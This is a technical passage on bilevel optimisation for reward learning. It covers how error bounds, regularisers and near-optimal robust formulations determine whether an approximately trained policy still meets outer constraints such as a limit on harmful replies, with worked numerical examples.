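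If moving the policy by a distance $d$ changes the outer objective $f$ by at most $Ld$, then a policy within $d$ of the exact inner solution gives an outer value within $Ld$ of the exact one. *Direct Search meets Frank-Wolfe* (2026) derives such a bound by assuming that the inner solver always returns a point within a fixed distance of the exact solution. This assumption is convenient, but a training run measures return and does not directly measure the distance. Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues note in *Bilevel Learning* that machine-learning methods often rely on approximate inner solutions, whereas classical bilevel optimisation assumed exact ones. Most of these machine-learning methods also assume that each outer setting has only one inner solution. Bounding the distance using the gap in return requires a further assumption about the shape of the inner problem.

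### Conditions that turn a gap into a distance

Optimisation papers usually state problems as minimisation, so let $g=-J$ be the inner cost and $g^*$ its lowest value for the current $x$. The inner gap is then $g(y)-g^*$.

The most demanding of the common conditions is strong convexity, which requires $g$ to curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction. There is then exactly one inner solution $y^*$, and

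$$g(y)-g^*\;\ge\;\frac{\mu}{2}\,\|y-y^*\|^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|y-y^*\|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\times\text{gap}}{\mu}} .$$

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition drops convexity and asks only that the slope be steep wherever the gap is large:

$$\|\nabla g(y)\|^2\;\ge\;2\mu\,\big(g(y)-g^*\big).$$

The function $y^2+2\sin^2 y$ from the previous section is not convex, but it satisfies the PL condition with $\mu=0.5$, which is why descent on the gap reached the right answer there. The condition also gives the square-root bound above, except that the distance is measured to the nearest inner solution, since there may be several.

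An error bound states the link to distance directly. In its gradient form it reads $\|\nabla g(y)\|\ge\mu\,\mathrm{dist}(y,S(x))$, where $\mathrm{dist}$ is the distance to the nearest exact solution. Kwon and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the PL condition when the inner problem has no constraints, though the constants can differ. Chen and colleagues use a version based on the gap:

$$\mathrm{dist}(y,S)^{\alpha}\;\le\;\rho\times\text{gap}.$$

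When $\alpha=1$, the distance shrinks in proportion to the gap, but when $\alpha=2$, making the distance 10 times smaller requires a gap 100 times smaller. For convex problems whose inner problem does not depend on the outer variable, the outer value of a nearly optimal point is provably at most $L(\rho\times\text{gap})^{1/\alpha}$ below the true optimum. The penalty lemma in the previous section gives no such lower bound.

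When the inner problem has several solutions, an error bound guarantees that the policy is close to one of them but doesn't determine which. Suppose the inner cost is $(y_1+y_2-1)^2$. It satisfies the PL condition, and every point on the line $y_1+y_2=1$ is an exact solution. If the outer objective is $y_1$, two runs that both solve the inner problem exactly can reach outer values that differ by any amount. So the designer still needs an assumption about how ties between inner solutions are broken.

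Error bounds make the outer problem better behaved. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) notes that the outer objective may be discontinuous when the inner problem is convex but not strongly convex. The running example is such a case, because its inner cost is linear in $q$ and its best policy flips at $m=0$. *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) shows that, under an error bound, the set of inner solutions changes smoothly enough with $x$ for an algorithm to find approximately stationary points, even when there are many inner solutions.

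### A quadratic example

The previous section's $y^2$ example shows the role of $\mu$ once its curvature can vary. Keep $y$ as the outer objective, let the inner cost be $\frac{\mu}{2}(y-x)^2$, and hold $x$ fixed. The exact inner solution is $y=x$. The penalised objective is

$$y+\frac{\lambda\mu}{2}(y-x)^2 .$$

It is lowest at

$$y=x-\frac{1}{\lambda\mu}.$$

The penalised answer therefore misses the exact one by $1/(\lambda\mu)$, and its inner gap is $1/(2\lambda^2\mu)$.

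| Curvature $\mu$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Shift from exact solution | Inner gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.00005 |

With the same weight of 10, the flatter problem gives an answer 100 times further from the exact solution. Raising the weight to 1,000 brings the shift back to 0.1, but the gap is then 100 times smaller than in the first row. So a tolerance that is strict for one inner problem can be far too loose for another.

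In this example, a designer could recover the first row by multiplying the inner cost by 100, which turns $\mu=0.01$ into $\mu=1$. Rescaling helps less when the inner problem has many variables, because the trouble is usually that a few directions are much flatter than the rest, and rescaling steepens every direction by the same factor.

The shift here is the same for every $x$, so the search over $x$ still ranks the settings correctly. If the curvature $\mu(x)$ depends on $x$, the shift does too. The lowest penalised value for a given $x$ is then $x-1/(2\lambda\mu(x))$, so a smaller $\mu(x)$ lowers it further. This biases the search towards settings where the inner problem is flat, because the policy can move further there for the same penalty. In reward learning, those settings are rewards that barely distinguish between behaviours.

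### Errors in values and gradients

Kwon and colleagues turn these observations into a general theorem. They write $\sigma=1/\lambda$ and compare two functions of the outer variable:

$$\psi(x)=\min_{y\in S(x)}f(x,y),\qquad \psi_\sigma(x)=\min_y\Big[f(x,y)+\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\text{gap}(x,y)\Big].$$

The exact problem minimises $\psi$, and the penalised problem minimises $\psi_\sigma$.

The main assumption is a proximal error bound, which also applies when the inner variable is constrained. For a point $y$, let $z$ minimise the inner objective plus the penalty $\|z-y\|^2/(2\rho)$. The bound replaces the gradient norm with $\|z-y\|/\rho$ and requires this quantity, whenever it is small, to be at least $\mu$ times the distance from $y$ to the nearest solution. This must hold for every $x$, and also after adding $\sigma f$ to the inner objective, for all $\sigma$ from zero up to some threshold.

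Under this assumption, the solution set moves by at most $L\sigma/\mu$ when $\sigma f$ enters the inner cost, where $L$ is again the steepest rate at which $f$ changes with the policy. A bound on values follows in two steps:

1. An exact inner solution pays no penalty, so $\psi_\sigma(x)\le\psi(x)$.
2. The penalised solution $y_\sigma$ has an exact solution within $L\sigma/\mu$ of it. The outer objective there is at most $L^2\sigma/\mu$ higher, so $\psi(x)\le\psi_\sigma(x)+L^2\sigma/\mu$.

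The two functions therefore differ by at most a constant times $\sigma/\mu$. In the quadratic example, $L = 1$ and the difference is exactly $\sigma/(2\mu)$, half the bound.

An algorithm that adjusts the reward by gradient descent needs the hypergradient as well as accurate values. The hypergradient is the derivative of $\psi$ with respect to $x$, including the effect of $x$ on the inner solution. Kwon and colleagues prove that the gradients of $\psi_\sigma$ and $\psi$ differ by $O(\sigma/\mu^3)$ if a regular solution path exists. A regular path means that at least one inner solution can be followed as $\sigma$ falls to zero without any limit on $y$ beginning or ceasing to bind, and that the curvature changes gradually along it. When $y$ has no limits and the second derivatives change gradually, the error bound guarantees such a path.

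The cube makes a large difference in flat problems. At $\mu=0.01$, $1/\mu$ is 100 and $1/\mu^3$ is a million. These factors appear in upper bounds, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the quadratic example, the gradient has no error. But a designer who relies on the theorem needs a far larger penalty to trust the direction of a reward update than to trust the outer value.

Two examples from the same paper show why both conditions are needed. The first keeps the outer objective $x^2+y^2$ of the 1987 example, but the inner problem minimises $xy$, with both variables in $[-1,1]$. The inner solution jumps from 1 to −1 as $x$ passes zero, and $\psi$ equals $x^2+1$ everywhere except at $x=0$, where it drops to 0. In the second, the inner problem minimises $(y-x)^2$, which is strongly convex in $y$, with $y$ in $[-1,1]$ and $x$ in $[-2,2]$. The inner solution equals $x$ when $x$ is between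 −1 and 1, and stays at the nearest endpoint otherwise. With the outer objective $f=-y$, $\psi$ therefore has kinks at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, where the hypergradient does not exist. Policies reach this kind of limit whenever the probability of an action reaches zero.

The running example has the jump, since the penalised policy flips at $m=1/\lambda=\sigma$, as the previous section showed. So no positive $\mu$ works for every margin. The bound on values also fails. At a margin of $\sigma/2$, always answering B lowers $f$ by 1 and adds 0.5 in penalty, so $\psi_\sigma$ is 0.5 below $\psi$. A heavier penalty moves this margin closer to zero, but the difference stays at 0.5.

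### What a regulariser buys

A bonus for randomness gives the inner problem the curvature it lacks. Shen and colleagues prove the resulting bound for tabular policies, using the Bellman penalty and a strongly convex regulariser of strength $\tau>0$. If a policy's Bellman penalty is at most $\varepsilon$, its distance from the unique best policy for the same reward is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\tau}$, and the best outer value of the relaxed problem is within

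$$L\sqrt{\varepsilon/\tau}$$

of the exact optimum. (The usual definition of strong convexity adds a factor of $\sqrt2$, and the distance should weight each state by its starting probability, as before.) The inner gap is never smaller than the Bellman penalty, so a small inner gap gives the same bound.

The proof also limits how much $f$ can worsen under full training, which the penalty lemma did not. Let $x_\varepsilon$ be the reward that solves the relaxed problem. Training a new policy to the regularised optimum on $x_\varepsilon$ changes $f$ by at most $L\sqrt{\varepsilon/\tau}$ from the reported value. The reported value is no worse than the exact optimum, so the fully trained policy is at most $L\sqrt{\varepsilon/\tau}$ worse than that optimum. The unregularised running example has no such bound. At $\lambda=50$ the reported value was $-0.875$, but full training gave $0.125$.

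This protection weakens as $\tau$ shrinks. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\tau=0.01$, the distance is at most 0.1. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $\tau=0.0001$, the bound is 1, which excludes very little when the choice is between two answers. To keep the bound fixed, the designer has to reduce the tolerance $\varepsilon$ in proportion to $\tau$.

The drawback of a large $\tau$ is that it makes the best policy more random. Suppose the inner objective in the running example includes $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy, the standard measure of its randomness. The best policy then answers B with probability $1/(1+e^{m/\tau})$. An inner gap of at most $0.02\,\tau$ guarantees that the actual probability is within 0.1 of that value.

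| Strength $\tau$ | How often the best policy answers B at $m=0.01$ | Gap that guarantees an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 26.9% | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 0.00002 |

At $\tau=0.1$ the guarantee is easy to meet, but the best policy chooses almost at random. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.001 brings it close to the original best policy, but the solver then has to be 100 times more accurate, and the old instability returns. Shen and colleagues show that the best policy moves by at most a constant divided by $\tau$ per unit change in the reward parameters. In this example, at $\tau=0.001$, raising the margin from 0 to 0.001 cuts the probability of B from 50% to 27%.

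### A tiny violation with a large effect

So far the inner solver has satisfied the inner problem's constraints and fallen short only on its objective. In *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2023) construct a small problem in which the inner solver reaches the best objective value but slightly violates a constraint. This ruins the outer solution, however small the violation.

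The outer problem chooses $x_1$ and $x_2$, each from an interval $[\underline{x}_i,\bar{x}_i]$ with a lower end of at least 1, to maximise

$$x_1-2y_{n+1}+y_{n+2}.$$

The inner problem chooses $y_1,\dots,y_{n+2}$ to maximise

$$y_1-y_n\,(x_1+x_2-y_{n+1}-y_{n+2})$$

subject to

$$y_1+y_n=\tfrac12,\qquad y_i^2\le y_{i+1}\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n-1,\qquad y_1,\dots,y_n\ge 0,$$

$$0\le y_{n+1}\le x_1,\qquad -x_2\le y_{n+2}\le x_2 .$$

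In an exact solution, $y_n$ cannot be zero, because the chain of inequalities $y_i^2\le y_{i+1}$ would then force every earlier variable to zero, and $y_1+y_n$ could not equal one half. Since $y_n$ is positive, an exact inner solution must make the bracket as small as possible, so $y_{n+1}=x_1$ and $y_{n+2}=x_2$. The chain then fixes the remaining variables, with $y_n=y_1^{2^{n-1}}$, so the inner solution is unique. The outer objective becomes $-x_1+x_2$, and its best value is $-\underline{x}_1+\bar{x}_2$.

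Now let the solver violate the squared constraints by up to $\varepsilon=2^{-2^{n-1}}$. It can set $y_i=2^{-2^{i-1}}$ for $i$ up to $n-1$ and $y_n=0$, which breaks only the last inequality of the chain, by exactly $\varepsilon$. The inner objective rises to $\tfrac12$, the highest value available. But with $y_n=0$, the bracket no longer affects the inner objective, and the solver can choose $y_{n+1}$ and $y_{n+2}$ freely. Under the optimistic reading it picks $y_{n+1}=0$ and $y_{n+2}=x_2$, and the outer objective appears to be $x_1+x_2$. Its best value is $\bar{x}_1+\bar{x}_2$, which exceeds the true optimum by

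$$\bar{x}_1+\underline{x}_1 .$$

This error doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, and widening the interval for $x_1$ can make it arbitrarily large. Under the pessimistic reading, the outer value is too low by $\bar{x}_2+\underline{x}_2$.

With both intervals running from 1 to 10, the results are as follows.

| Inner solution used | Chosen $(x_1,x_2)$ | Outer value reported | Outer value with the exact inner solution |
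|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1, 10) | 9 | 9 |
| Slightly infeasible, optimistic | (10, 10) | 20 | 0 |
| Slightly infeasible, pessimistic | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

The problem can be small. At $n=5$ the required violation is $2^{-16}$, about $1.5\times10^{-5}$, which a tolerance of $10^{-8}$ would exclude. At $n=6$ it is $2^{-32}$, about $2.3\times10^{-10}$, which that tolerance allows, and the inner problem has only 8 variables and 16 constraints. This inner problem also passes the usual checks for a well-posed problem, with a convex set of permitted points and coefficients of 1 in its constraints. Beck and colleagues stress that solvers for general non-convex problems cannot avoid such tolerances, because they finish in finite time only if some violation is acceptable.

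The theorem concerns small violations of inner constraints, not a small inner gap. Most policy training has no constraints like the chain of squares, because a network's output layer normally guarantees probabilities that are positive and sum to one. The theorem is more relevant to an inner safety constraint, such as a cost limit that training meets only approximately.

The same error can still occur when every constraint is satisfied exactly. In the example with $n=6$, $y_6$ is then about $2.3\times10^{-10}$. If $x_1=x_2=10$ and the solver chooses $y_7=0$ instead of 10, it loses only $10y_6$, or about $2.3\times10^{-9}$, in the inner objective. A tolerance of $10^{-8}$ on the inner gap allows this, and the outer value again appears to be 20 instead of 0. This happens because $y_7$ matters a great deal to the outer problem, but its effect on the inner objective is multiplied by the tiny $y_6$.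 In policy training, the frequency of a situation can be the small multiplier. If a prompt makes up one in ten million of the training prompts, a reply to it that scores one point too low reduces the average reward by only $10^{-7}$, however much the designer cares about that reply.

### Linear problems behave better

Beck and colleagues attribute the bad behaviour to the non-linear terms. For linear problems without outer constraints on the inner response, they prove that a nearly feasible, nearly optimal pair $(\hat x,\hat y)$ lies within a constant times $\varepsilon$ of an exactly feasible pair, and that the outer values of the two pairs differ by at most another constant times $\varepsilon$. The proof also needs a mild condition on the inner problem's dual variables. The constants can be large, but the number of digits needed to write them grows only polynomially with the size of the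 problem. They left open whether similar bounds hold for general convex inner problems.

The proof covers feasible pairs but does not establish that the best pair stays close to the true best. Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *Calmness of the Solution-Set Mapping for Linear Bilevel and Pricing Problems*. If the limits in the constraints change by a small amount, every optimal solution of the changed problem is within a constant times that amount of an optimal solution of the original. The result fails once an outer constraint depends on the inner response. In one of their examples, loosening an inner constraint by any positive amount moves the best outer choice from 0 to 1.

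In these linear problems, the outer variable changes the inner constraints but not the inner objective, the reverse of reward learning. Reward learning is closer to the pricing problems in the same paper, where one party sets prices and the other minimises its total cost at those prices. Lefebvre and colleagues prove stability for pricing problems too, as long as the change does not tighten the outer constraints.

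Stability of pairs does not guarantee that the returned policy is close to optimal for the returned $x$, because the nearby exact pair may have a different $x$. In the running example, the penalty method at $\lambda=50$ returned a margin of 0.005 and a policy that always answers B. That pair is 0.005 away from an exact pair with a margin of zero and the same policy. But full training on the 0.005 margin gives a policy that always answers A. A useful guarantee for reward learning has to hold $x$ fixed and compare the returned policy with the best policy for that reward.

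### Which conditions plausibly hold for neural policies?

The inner objective cannot be strongly convex in a network's parameters, because the best parameters are not unique. Reordering the hidden units changes the parameters but leaves the policy the same.

The PL condition is more likely to hold. Kwon and colleagues cite results showing that over-parameterised networks, which have more parameters than they need to fit their data, can satisfy it. But those results come from supervised learning, where the network fits fixed targets. In reinforcement learning, the return is not known to satisfy uniform growth conditions, and Shen and colleagues point only to PL-type inequalities whose constant varies with the policy. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) describes global PL and uniform error-bound assumptions as quite restrictive for inner problems with many solutions.

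Suppose that, in the running example, a network produces a score $\theta$ and answers B with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the standard way to turn a score into a probability. The slope of the return with respect to $\theta$ then has size $mq(1-q)$, while the gap is still $mq$. At $m=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, the slope is 0.0025 and the gap is 0.005. At $q=0.99$, the gap has nearly doubled but the slope has fallen to about 0.0001. A policy that confidently gives the wrong answer therefore receives almost no gradient, and a developer who watches the gradient could conclude that training has finished. Kwon and colleagues' weaker condition doesn't help, since it applies exactly where the slope is small. Restricting $\theta$ to between −10 and 10 restores a positive constant, but at this margin the constant is only about $2\times10^{-8}$, and the bound on gradients divides by its cube.

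The most plausible error bound comes from measuring distance between the policies' outputs and ignoring their parameters. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Shen and colleagues' framework covers this as a regulariser. Let $\tau$ be the strength of this penalty, and treat a whole reply as one decision. A standard identity then gives

$$\text{inner gap}=\tau\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big],$$

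where $\pi$ is the trained policy, $\pi^*$ the best one, and KL the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It follows that for any class of replies, the two policies' overall rates differ by at most $\sqrt{\text{gap}/(2\tau)}$. This holds however the network represents the policy, and however many replies are possible.

The bound is hard to use in practice for two reasons. First, the gap is measured against the best of all policies, including any that the network cannot represent, and developers do not know that policy's return. If more training raises the objective by 0.001, the earlier gap was at least 0.001, but a flat training curve puts no upper limit on it. Second, the bound applies to an average over prompts. For a prompt that makes up a share $p$ of the training data, it grows to $\sqrt{\text{gap}/(2\tau p)}$. With $\tau=0.01$ and a gap of 0.0002,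 any reply rate is within 10 percentage points of its exact value on average. For a prompt that appears once in a thousand, the bound exceeds 100%, so it gives no information.

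## Do outer constraints still hold when the inner policy is only nearly optimal?

The bounds in the previous section limit how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the best one. A designer with an outer constraint can instead require only that the policy meet the constraint, however much it differs from the best one. Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, accept a setting $x$ of the outer variable only if the outer constraint holds for every inner solution within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best.

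In the notation used so far, the near-optimal set contains every policy whose inner gap is at most $\delta$:

$$Z(x;\delta)=\{z:\ \text{inner gap}(x,z)\le\delta\}.$$

The near-optimal robust problem is then

$$\min_{x\in X,\;y\in S(x)} f(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x,z)\le 0\ \text{ for every } z\in Z(x;\delta).$$

With $\delta=0$, the constraint must hold for every tied best policy, which is the pessimistic version from the first section. With a very large $\delta$, it must hold for every policy that the inner problem allows. The objective $f$ stays optimistic, because the designer evaluates it at the most favourable of the tied best policies. Besançon and colleagues also describe a stricter version that uses the worst value of $f$ over the near-optimal set.

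### A linear example

Their first example has one variable at each level. The outer problem is to minimise $x\ge 0$, and the inner problem is to maximise $y$ subject to $y\le 1+x/10$. The outer constraint is $y\ge 1-x/10$.

The exact solution is $x=0$, $y=1$, which meets the constraint with nothing to spare. If the inner solver can fall short by up to 0.1, it may return any value from 0.9 to 1, and every one of these except 1 breaks the constraint. To protect the constraint, the designer needs the worst acceptable response to satisfy it:

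$$1+\frac{x}{10}-0.1\;\ge\;1-\frac{x}{10},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\ge 0.5 .$$

For a general tolerance $\delta$, the protected optimum is $x=5\delta$, so protecting against a small error requires only a small change in $x$. Without that change, even the smallest error can break the constraint.

Exact solutions often leave no slack in the outer constraints, because a designer who is minimising something tends to push until a constraint stops them. Besançon and colleagues solved 100 linear bilevel problems optimistically, then checked whether small inner deviations could break an outer constraint. In 57 problems, they could at the smallest tolerance tested, which was 1% of the inner objective or 0.05, whichever was larger. Only one constraint failed in 40 of those 57. The problems were made by moving constraints from the inner to the outer level of existing test problems, so the 57% is not an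 estimate for reward learning.

### Finding the worst acceptable policy

The definition contains one constraint for each near-optimal policy, which usually means infinitely many. An adversarial subproblem reduces them to one:

$$\max_{z}\;G(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{inner gap}(x,z)\le\delta .$$

If the maximum is at most zero, no near-optimal policy breaks the constraint. With several outer constraints, the designer solves one subproblem for each. The relaxed problem behind the penalty method covers the same near-optimal set, but its solution is the policy that suits the designer best.

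In reward learning, solving the subproblem would mean training a policy to violate the outer constraint as much as possible while losing at most $\delta$ of return. For linear problems, any feasible solution of the subproblem's dual gives an upper bound on the violation, so finding one with a low enough bound proves that $x$ is safe. For a neural policy, training can only search for violations, and it may miss some that exist.

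Underestimating the best return has the opposite effect. Developers then underestimate inner gaps too, so their search admits policies outside the near-optimal set, and they may reject a safe reward.

### The margin rule

Suppose the designer in the running example has reversed the reward, so that the acceptable answer B leads the harmful answer A by $d$ (in the earlier notation, $m=-d$). The best policy then always answers B. As before, a policy's departure from the best one equals its inner gap divided by the margin, so a policy with a gap of $\varepsilon$ answers A with probability

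$$a=\frac{\varepsilon}{d},$$

up to a maximum of 1. The constraint $q\ge 0.95$ allows A in at most 5% of replies. With an inner gap of 0.0001, it holds only if $d$ is at least $0.0001/0.05=0.002$. The rule is

$$\text{required inner accuracy}=\text{allowed violation}\times\text{reward margin}.$$

The table applies it to a policy with an inner gap of up to 0.0001.

| Lead of B over A, $d$ | Highest possible rate of A | $f$ if the policy always answers B | $f$ at the highest rate of A |
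|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100% | −0.490 | 0.510 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −0.395 | −0.295 |
| 0.002 | 5% | −0.280 | −0.230 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Protecting the 5% limit raises $f$ from the exact optimistic value of −0.5 to −0.28. The cautious designer's lead of 0.001 from the first section very nearly minimises the worst value of $f$ in the last column, but it doesn't meet the limit. So protecting the objective alone is not enough when the designer also has a firm limit on harm.

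A designer can meet a stricter limit with a larger margin or with better training. Lowering the limit from 5% to 1% requires either a lead of 0.01, which raises $f$ to 1, or an inner gap of 0.00002 at the old lead of 0.002. The guarantee also depends on knowing the gap. At the old lead, a policy with a gap of 0.001, ten times the assumed value, gives the harmful answer half the time.

Besançon and colleagues define the radius of near-optimal feasibility as the largest tolerance for which the protected problem still has a solution. If the designer can't make B's lead larger than 0.01, the radius here is $0.05\times 0.01=0.0005$. If training is less accurate than that, no available reward can guarantee the 5% limit. When there are several constraints, the radius can be finite even if $x$ has no limit of its own. In one of their examples, the protected constraints are $4(y+\delta)\le 11+x$ and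 $2(y+\delta)\le 13-x$, where $y$ is the inner solution. Raising $x$ loosens the first and tightens the second. At $x=5$, where $y=0$, both allow a tolerance of up to 4. (The paper gives the radius as 5, which its own constraints rule out.)

### Testing the slack

When a designer can't solve the adversarial subproblem, a simpler test is available. Suppose an exact inner solution satisfies the constraint with slack $s$, meaning $G=-s$, and moving the policy by a distance $r$ changes $G$ by at most $Kr$. Every policy within a distance of

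$$\frac{s}{K}$$

then satisfies the constraint too. If the whole near-optimal set lies within that distance, the constraint is safe. Besançon and colleagues add a shortcut for inner problems with a bounded set of responses, but they print its inequality backwards. The slack must be at least $K$ times the largest possible distance, and the paper has "at most".

This test needs an error bound to convert the inner gap into a distance. For a language model trained with a drift penalty of strength $\tau$, the previous section's bound on reply rates, $\sqrt{\text{gap}/(2\tau)}$, will do. If the best policy gives harmful answers 2% of the time and the limit is 5%, the slack is 0.03, and the constraint is safe when

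$$\text{gap}\le 2\tau\,(0.03)^2=0.0018\,\tau .$$

At $\tau=0.01$, this is 0.000018. The permitted gap here is proportional to the square of the slack, so halving the slack requires training to be four times as accurate.

The penalty itself also uses up some of the slack. In the running example, with an entropy bonus of strength 0.001, the best policy still answers A 5% of the time when B leads by about 0.003, so even exact training leaves no slack there.

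### Many steps and rare prompts

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of the margin rule for tasks with many steps. Their designer adds rewards to certain states and wants the policy to visit those states. Let $b$ be the difference in return between the best policy and the best deterministic policy that is not optimal. If every optimal policy gives the designer the highest possible payoff, then every policy with an inner gap of at most $\delta$ gives at least

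$$1-\frac{\delta}{b}$$

of that payoff. The proof treats a policy as a mixture of deterministic ones. Each suboptimal component costs at least $b$, so together they can have a weight of at most $\delta/b$. In the running example, $b$ is simply $d$.

When there are many situations, $b$ can be tiny, because a deterministic policy might err only in a situation that rarely occurs. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants every near-optimal deterministic policy to avoid forbidden actions. They solve a version of the problem in which the designer picks one permitted policy and sets the rewards so that it scores highest. When actions don't affect which situations come next, their solution makes the permitted action's reward in each situation exceed that of every alternative by at least $\delta$ divided by the situation's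 frequency.

For a chatbot that answers separate prompts, this means the acceptable answer needs a large reward margin on rare prompts. If a prompt makes up one in a thousand and the tolerance is 0.0001, a lead of 0.1 is enough when the policy always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If the policy samples its replies and at most 5% of them may be unacceptable on that prompt, the lead must be 2. The reward model would then predict that people choose the acceptable answer 88% of the time, even if they split almost evenly.

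A limit on the overall rate of harm is much easier to meet. If the acceptable answer leads by at least $d$ on every prompt, harmful answers make up at most $\delta/d$ of all replies, however the prompts are distributed. But the harm can still be concentrated on a few rare prompts.

### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

In the running example at $\lambda=50$, the penalty method returned a policy that always answers B, with an inner gap of 0.005. At that tolerance, every policy is near-optimal for the returned reward, including the one that always answers A. The reported solution satisfies the 5% limit only because the search selected a favourable policy.

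Assuming the worst about exact ties doesn't fix this. Under the pessimistic reading with $\delta=0$, any positive lead for B, even 0.0000001, satisfies the constraint because it makes the best policy unique. But training with an inner gap of 0.0001 could still produce the harmful answer every time. To allow for near-ties, the designer has to choose a margin that matches the accuracy of training.

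It also gives the designer a problem that has a solution, unlike the pessimistic version of this example. Pujara and Sinha give conditions that guarantee a pessimistic solution. One of them requires every best response at one setting to be close to a best response at neighbouring settings. This fails here because every policy is optimal at a margin of zero, but only one is optimal on either side. With a tolerance of 0.0001 and a 5% limit, the designer has to stay away from the tie, and the protected problem has a solution at $d=0.002$.

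Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, apply the same worst-case assumption to games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower may choose any single action within $\delta$ of its best. They point out that this tolerance also covers errors in the follower's view of the payoffs. In reward learning, if noise changes the reward of each reply by at most 0.00005, a policy optimal for the noisy reward has an inner gap of at most 0.0001 under the intended reward. This connects uncertainty about the numbers in the inner problem with uncertainty about how the inner decision-maker will respond, which Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022) treat separately in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*.

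Gan and colleagues' definition excludes actions that fall short by exactly $\delta$. If it included them, the leader in some games could approach the best guaranteed payoff without reaching it.

### What protection costs

A worst-case guarantee is conservative, because training doesn't select for the most harmful policy with a given return. In the running example this makes no difference, since every policy with a gap of $\varepsilon$ answers A at exactly the rate $\varepsilon/d$. With thousands of prompts, a policy can lose the same amount of return in many harmless ways, and the worst case may be very unlikely. But training errors aren't random, because a policy that hasn't finished learning tends to keep behaviours from its starting model, and those may be the ones the designer wants to remove.

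Gan and colleagues show that in some games the leader loses little by protecting itself against a nearly optimal follower. Suppose that for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes this action beat all others by at least $\Delta$. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta<\Delta$, full protection lowers the leader's payoff by at most $\delta/\Delta$. The leader plays the strategy that strongly favours the desired response with probability $\delta/\Delta$, and otherwise plays its original strategy. The desired response then beats every alternative by at least $\delta$, so no alternative is near-optimal.

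Their follower always picks a single action, however, so protection raises $f$ much less. If the policy in the running example had to give the same answer every time, a lead just above 0.0001 would be enough, and $f$ would rise only from −0.5 to about −0.49. A policy that can mix its answers needs a lead of 0.002 to stay within the 5% limit, which raises $f$ to −0.28. Language models normally sample their replies, so the larger increase applies to them.

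Sometimes no protected solution exists. Of 1,000 small random problems, Besançon and colleagues found 366 without one at a tolerance of 0.01 and 676 at a tolerance of 12. Some of the 366 may have had no solution even with exact inner responses. Where solutions remained, protection barely affected the outer objective, but that comparison excludes the problems protection affected most, those it made unsolvable.

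Wu and colleagues show by example how a limited budget can rule out a robust solution. An agent can take one path to a goal worth 3 or a second path to a goal worth 2, and the designer may place a reward on a square along the second path. The designer's budget is 1. Spending all of it makes the two paths tie at 3, so the designer gets a payoff of 1 if the agent breaks the tie favourably and 0 otherwise. With a slightly larger budget, the designer could make the second path strictly better. In general, they prove that a robust solution exists if the designer can reach the best optimistic payoff without spending the whole budget. The agent may still have several best policies, provided they are all equally good for the designer.

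Robust solutions can also be hard to compute. An ordinary optimistic solution to a two-player game of this kind is easy to compute, but Gan and colleagues prove that finding even a good approximation to the robust one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar result for finding the smallest change to a reward that rules out forbidden actions. The difficulty comes from the number of permitted policies, which can be exponential. It disappears when actions don't affect later situations, because the designer can then treat each situation separately.

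Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, show that under fairly general conditions the protected problem stays in the same complexity class as the original bilevel problem. The adversarial subproblem is often just the inner problem with a different objective and one extra constraint, so checking a proposed solution is the same kind of problem as before. An exception is when the outer constraint is a convex, non-linear function of the inner variable, since maximising such a function is hard in general. This result is compatible with the hardness proofs, because protection can make an easy problem hard without moving it out of a complexity class that contains both easy and hard problems.

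Faster algorithms may partly help. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) and *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) develop gradient methods for the pessimistic problem, which scale better than the exact solvers in most of this literature. But they address ties between exact inner solutions, and the main concern here is near-ties.

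A designer might instead penalise violations of the outer constraint, as penalty methods do with the inner gap. This doesn't help if the penalty applies only to the optimistic policy. At a margin of zero in the running example, that policy always answers B and incurs no penalty. Penalties can also fail for mathematical reasons. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) contains a problem that has a unique solution but whose penalised version is unbounded, whatever the penalty weight.

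### Learned policies

The results for sequential tasks by Wu and colleagues and Banihashem and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. A limited literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that guarantees an outer constraint for every near-optimal neural policy. Recent work on bilevel reinforcement learning makes other assumptions about the inner response. For example, *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) considers a leader who can observe a follower's behaviour but not its reward, and its theory assumes that the follower always responds with its optimal policy.

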